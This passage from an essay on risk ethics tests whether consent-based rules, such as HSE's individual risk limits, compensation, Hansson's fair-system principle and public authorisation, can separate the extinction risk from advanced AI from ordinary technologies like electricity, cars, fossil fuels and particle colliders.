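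| Vaccines | About 2 compensated claims per million doses (US) | Low, except in polio outbreaks | Refusal, but not from spreading virus | Mostly | No-fault fund (US) | Safer vaccines | Personal consent or elected legislatures |
| Fossil fuels | About 1 in 2,900 a year from air pollution | Low for smoke, higher for warming | Almost none | Weak | Rare | Good for smoke, slow for carbon dioxide | National governments |
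| Nuclear deterrence | 1 in 6,250 to 1 in 250 a year, based on Hellman's guesses | High, not total | None | Between nuclear powers | Little after a war | Only before a war | Some within nuclear states |
| Trinity and colliders | Near zero if the physics is right | Total | None | None | None | Only beforehand | Governments and scientists |
| Geoengineering and gene research | Unknown | High | None | None | Possible, but cause hard to prove | Good in laboratories, risky once aerosols are in use | A city council for gene research, nobody for the stratosphere |
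| Advanced AI | Disputed; about 1 in 100 a year on Hubinger's figure | Total | None | None for most people | None | Only beforehand | No specific mandate |

On Hubinger's figure, AI is the largest known risk in the table, but it is only two and a half times the top of the range for deterrence. If the risk of extinction is instead one in 10,000 over a decade, or one in 100,000 a year, it is smaller than the risk from cars or air pollution. In that case, the size of the risk is not a reason to treat AI as worse than either.

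Correlation clearly separates AI from electricity, cars and most vaccination, but not from the Trinity test or particle colliders. It only partly separates AI from nuclear war and the worst fears about geoengineering and modified bacteria. Being unable to opt out doesn't single out AI either, since the same is true of polluted air, a nuclear winter, a strangelet or a dimmer sun.

Reciprocity is the least useful feature for distinguishing AI risk from other risks. It is also missing for a pedestrian too poor to drive, a fruit dealer under New York's wires in 1889, a child who catches vaccine-derived polio, a labourer in Bihar, a farmer in Kenya, and everyone exposed to the colliders or a geoengineering programme. If every unreciprocated risk of death required consent, the objection that the argument proves too much would apply again.

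Nobody could compensate the victims of a collider disaster, and few victims of air pollution or nuclear war could expect much compensation. The possibility of correction does not separate AI from the Trinity test, the colliders or a full-scale nuclear war, and only partly separates it from carbon dioxide emissions. Lack of authorisation does not separate AI from the colliders or geoengineering. Nor does it separate AI from nuclear deterrence for people in countries without nuclear weapons, or from Britain's emissions for Indian farm workers, who never authorised them.

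The colliders resemble AI in almost every column except the size of the risk. Someone who accepts them but wants to stop advanced AI development must therefore argue mainly from probability, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI. Nuclear deterrence may be about as dangerous as AI for each person, but a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could have children. If that difference is what makes AI worse, the objection is Parfit's, about the loss of future generations, and it would remain even if everyone alive consented.

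## Consent rules that leave ordinary technology standing

A veto for every exposed person would shut down the power company along with the AI laboratory. Weaker rules might keep part of what people want from consent and still leave the lights on. Four candidates are:

1. The individual limit: nobody may expose a person to more than a fixed yearly chance of death without that person's consent.
2. The compensation rule: nobody may expose a person, without their consent, to a harm that no payment could make good.
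3. Hansson's rule: nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.
4. The authorisation rule: nobody may create a realistic chance of irreversible harm to everyone unless an accountable public body has authorised it.

The table uses an individual limit of one in 10,000 a year, a British figure explained below. It counts payments to a victim's family as compensation, and for AI, it covers only the risk of extinction.

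| Case | Individual limit | Compensation rule | Hansson's rule | Authorisation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Passes | Passes | Passes today | Outside the rule |
| Automobiles | Pass today, failed in Britain in 1934 | Pass | Pass, except perhaps for people too poor to drive | Outside the rule |
| Vaccines | Pass | Pass where a fund exists | Pass | Outside the rule |
| Fossil fuels | Fail | Mostly fail | Fail for many outsiders | Smoke is outside the rule, warming fails |
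| Nuclear deterrence | Fails on Hellman's guesses | Fails | Unproven | Fails for people outside the nuclear states |
| Trinity and colliders | Pass | Fail | Pass if the physics is right | Trinity doubtful, colliders outside the rule |
| Geoengineering and gene research | Unknown | Fail on the worst fears | Unknown | Local approval for gene research, none for the stratosphere |
| Advanced AI | Fails on Hubinger's figure | Fails | Unproven | Fails so far |

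### A limit on each person's risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decides whether an industrial risk is tolerable. HSE normally rules out an activity, however large its benefits, if it imposes a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 on members of the public "in the wider interest of society", or above one in 1,000 on workers. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

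HSE gives electricity as an example of a risk of about one in a million. New York's wires in 1889 posed a risk of about one in 120,000, which falls in the middle band, so a company that left up worn insulation it could have repaired would fail. American pedestrians and cyclists face a risk of about one in 33,000, and driving passes if governments do what they reasonably can to make it safer. British roads in 1934 fail outright, because the risk to pedestrians and cyclists was about one in 9,000. Air pollution from fossil fuels also fails outright, at about one in 2,900 worldwide and one in 4,400 in Britain.

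Few people would now defend how dangerous roads were in 1934. A ban on burning fossil fuels at today's levels is harder to accept, because a limit that applies regardless of the benefits would forbid it even where going without them would kill more people. HSE does allow risks above its limit for exceptional reasons, and it calls its figures guidelines.

Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI, about one in 100 a year, is 100 times the limit. HSE puts a person's total risk of death at about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so AI would roughly double it if Hubinger is right. Someone who thinks there is a one in 100 chance that Hubinger's estimate is right, and otherwise assumes no risk, would put the risk at the limit.

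A limit on each person's risk treats extinction and scattered deaths alike, so regulators often add a stricter limit for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 per year. It took this limit from the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around large industrial installations. Parliament discussed the danger, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

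There is no agreed limit for the chance of eight billion deaths, and extending existing limits gives very different answers. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same as in HSE's criterion would allow at most a one in 800 billion chance of extinction a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear limit that falls with the square of the number of deaths. Extended to everyone alive, it would allow a chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. Both calculations stretch rules for industrial accidents far beyond their purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), suggests a limit of one in 100 million to one in a billion. He reasons that extinction must be less acceptable than a nuclear meltdown, for which he takes the limit to be one in ten million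 a year.

### Risk limits for AI companies

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Most developers have chosen capability thresholds, which call for extra precautions once a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Developers seldom say what probability of disaster they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because its framework mentioned only "severe harm", without defining it.

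Koessler and colleagues propose that companies state a risk limit first and use it to choose capability thresholds. For now, they would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause. They warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set one. Experience since then supports them. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, then moved them as competition increased. Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity* reports that Anthropic this year dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

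Small risks also add up. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for the debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. Without a combined limit, an AI company could divide the risk of extinction into several scenarios and meet the limit for each one, even if the total was too high. Ten companies that each imposed a risk of one in 10,000 would together expose everyone to a risk of about one in 1,000. A limit therefore has to cover AI development as a whole, and somebody has to divide the allowed risk among companies. Häggström's warning about successive releases implies that it also has to be divided among models.

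Many developers measure marginal risk, the amount of risk a model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose different baselines. Koessler and colleagues point out that if the baseline includes the danger from competitors' models, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted by Gulf News, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". Under a limit as strict as Russell's, this uncertainty counts against the companies. To put the risk below one in 100 million a year, a person would have to give Hubinger's estimate less than a one in a million chance of being right. Hardly anyone could justify such confidence, so Russell's limit is close to a ban. It would also let almost any pessimist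 with some credibility block almost any technology. Evidence could make more difference under HSE's figure.

### Harm that nobody could compensate

Nobody can compensate the dead, so a strict reading of the compensation rule forbids driving, which can kill people, and brings back the problem of paralysis. Counting payments to the family as compensation avoids this. Oddly, though, a driver would then need consent from a hermit, who has no family to pay, but not from a father of three.

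Somebody must also be able to identify the victims. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which makes five out of 1,000 exposed people ill. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify all five. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, so fifteen people fall ill and nobody can tell which five would otherwise have stayed healthy. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, so nobody may ever discover that the chemical does harm.

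A manufacturer could pay the first group in full and each of the 15 leukaemia patients a third of the damages. It would probably pay nothing for the third chemical. Coal smoke is more like the second and third chemicals than the first, which is why compensation for it is rare. A fund that paid every patient a share could bring some pollution within the rule, which would improve on present practice.

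The rule is much less credible when applied to colliders. Nobody could compensate the victims of a black hole, so CERN would have needed everyone's consent, however small the chance of creating one. To exempt colliders, the rule would also need a probability limit, which would then account for most of the distinction between colliders and AI.

### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson assumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. He starts with a rule that allows any risk whose total benefits outweigh it, which *Risk Ethics* calls the collectivist principle. This rule would let a factory endanger its neighbours whenever its customers gained enough. The individualist principle instead allows a risk only if the benefits to the exposed person outweigh it. Under that rule, anyone could forbid a stranger to drive past her, because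 the driving puts her at risk and she gains nothing from it.

Hansson then lets people exchange risks. Each person may drive if everyone may, provided the arrangement benefits them all. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. One person may live near a factory whose product she never buys, but use something made at a distant factory. Someone who lives near that distant factory may in turn buy the first factory's product. Hansson therefore requires that the whole social system of risk-taking work to the advantage of each person exposed to risk.

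Another problem he finds is that a society might give all its dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. To exclude this, he requires that the risk be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

This rule keeps one part of the idea of consent, that the exposed person is owed a reason why *she* may be exposed, beyond the good it does for others. Nobody has to ask her anything. Modern electricity and most vaccination pass. So does driving, for a pedestrian who benefits from buses and deliveries. Britain's roads in 1934 fail, because a tenth of households had cars and everybody else bore much of the danger. The farm labourer in Bihar also has a good complaint. Of the four rules, this one gives the most credible results.

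The rule is less helpful for AI. Extinction would kill everyone alike, so the danger is equally shared and any unfairness must lie in the benefits. A farmer in Kenya might reasonably complain that most of the profits go to shareholders elsewhere. But if governments shared the gains equally, even Harris's bet, with its 20% chance of extinction, could satisfy the rule for anyone who valued utopia highly enough. Hansson sets no upper limit on the risk, and his own doubt about hypothetical consent, that people weigh such gambles differently, applies to his rule too.

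An AI company could also argue that its work is part of modern technology, which as a whole has made almost everyone better off, but that argument would permit any single risk. It makes more sense to compare modern technology with and without the risk in question, and nobody has shown that advanced AI improves each person's prospects on that comparison.

### Authorisation by a public body

The authorisation rule does not apply to electricity, cars or vaccines, since none of them could irreversibly harm everyone, and ordinary law still governs them. Because the rule covers only realistic risks, Häggström would not need a permit to cross the street. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, similarly defines a risk as a "real or realistic possibility" of harm, even if nobody can quantify it. A disaster that contradicts well-tested physics hardly qualifies, provided outsiders can check the physics,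 which they could not do for the Trinity nuclear test.

The rule covers carbon dioxide emissions, because the warming they cause lasts for centuries and affects everyone. It would also cover spraying particles into the stratosphere, but not launching an empty balloon. Advanced AI currently fails the rule because no public body has authorised a company to risk human extinction. The bills now before legislators would forbid superintelligence.

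A majority cannot consent for people who voted against it. If Hansson is right about what "consent" means, a majority vote gives authority instead. Majority rule is usually defended on the grounds that the losers can win the next vote, but that defence fails when there may not be another vote. The best reply is to require both majority authorisation and a limit on the risk to each person that no majority may exceed. Judge Van Brunt suggested something similar in 1889, when he doubted that a legislature could authorise deadly wires over an open street.

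Children are a separate problem because they cannot vote. Parents may accept the risk of an operation for a child, but only for the child's benefit. To accept the risk of AI on children's behalf, a legislature would have to show that doing so improved their prospects, which Hansson's rule also requires.

There is also no world electorate, which matters more for granting permission than for refusing it. A country can forbid its own companies to endanger foreigners without asking the foreigners, but it can't accept the danger on their behalf. Global permission would need something like the institution Morrow and colleagues proposed for climate experiments. Requiring every government to agree would restore the veto, since any one of them could block permission.

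A defender of AI can fairly say that requiring permission nobody can grant amounts to a ban. That is largely true today, but governments could change it, and some company leaders seem to want them to. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would stop if everyone else did, and he takes this as a signal to governments to step in. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

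### Sunstein on precaution

Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) criticises the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against a possible serious danger even when the evidence is weak. Sunstein objects that the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power may mean more coal smoke. Slow approval of a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. A halt to AI faces the same objection because patients may die waiting for cures that the halt delays.

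Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes. If nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, regulators should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should also consider what the precaution costs and whether it could cause a catastrophe of its own.

If Abbass is right that percentages for AI risk are meaningless, that doesn't help the companies' case, because Sunstein's principle is meant for that situation. The worst result of going ahead is extinction, while the worst result of an international pause is probably years of preventable deaths, and most of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the benefits and risks in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). She expects most people to agree that getting the benefits sooner is not worth a risk of whole percentage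 points of destroying civilisation.

The principle is much less useful for judging a pause by one company, which might let a more reckless rival take the lead. It also doesn't clearly settle the question of nuclear deterrence, since keeping the weapons and giving them up could both end in catastrophe.

A rule based only on worst outcomes would forbid nearly everything, so it should apply only to plausible dangers, though these need not be proven. Hansson describes someone who checks a revolver and says he knows it is unloaded. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. People rightly want stronger evidence of safety when a mistake would do more harm.

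### Whether the rules are special pleading

Someone who likes electricity and fears AI can always find a rule that requires consent for AI but not for electricity. The four rules are more than special pleading only if they can be justified without reference to either technology and sometimes lead to conclusions their supporters don't want.

The limit on individual risk may partly have been set to fit technology people already accept. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually copy limits from other industries, and that some consider the risks people accept in activities such as driving. A limit chosen that way will spare most familiar technology, and HSE admits that its own limits "rarely bite". Still, much of the world's air pollution exceeds HSE's limit, and HSE published it long before chatbots like Claude existed, so it wasn't chosen to single them out.

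Hansson's rule has a better defence because he derived it from cases about cars, factories and social class, and because it counts against some profitable and familiar practices.

The terms "irreversible" and "everyone" in the authorisation rule have a justification that doesn't depend on AI, though they seem chosen to fit it and make this rule look the most suspicious. People can have a say about an extinction only beforehand, whereas public control of the wires in New York came late and still did some good. The same reasoning would have applied to the Trinity test if the danger had been realistic, and it applies to governments as much as to companies.

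Steigleder distinguishes risks that people must be free to impose, because a general ban would restrict everyone's freedom too much, from risks that need sufficient justification, because general permission would endanger people's well-being too much. This gives him a reason to spare ordinary activities that doesn't depend on their familiarity. A ban on driving or making toast would restrict almost everybody, whereas a ban on building superintelligence would directly restrict a small number of companies, though patients might also lose by it.

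None of this settles where a realistic risk begins, so Holm's doubt about thresholds remains. But a line can be partly arbitrary without being special pleading. Britain could have set the speed limit in its towns at 29 or 31 mph, and a driver doing 100 would break it either way. Similarly, the exact limit makes no difference to anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate, which is 100 times HSE's limit for members of the public and at least a million times Russell's. The choice does matter to someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 a year. HSE's rule for individuals would tolerate that risk if developers had made it as low as they reasonably could, while Russell's would forbid it.
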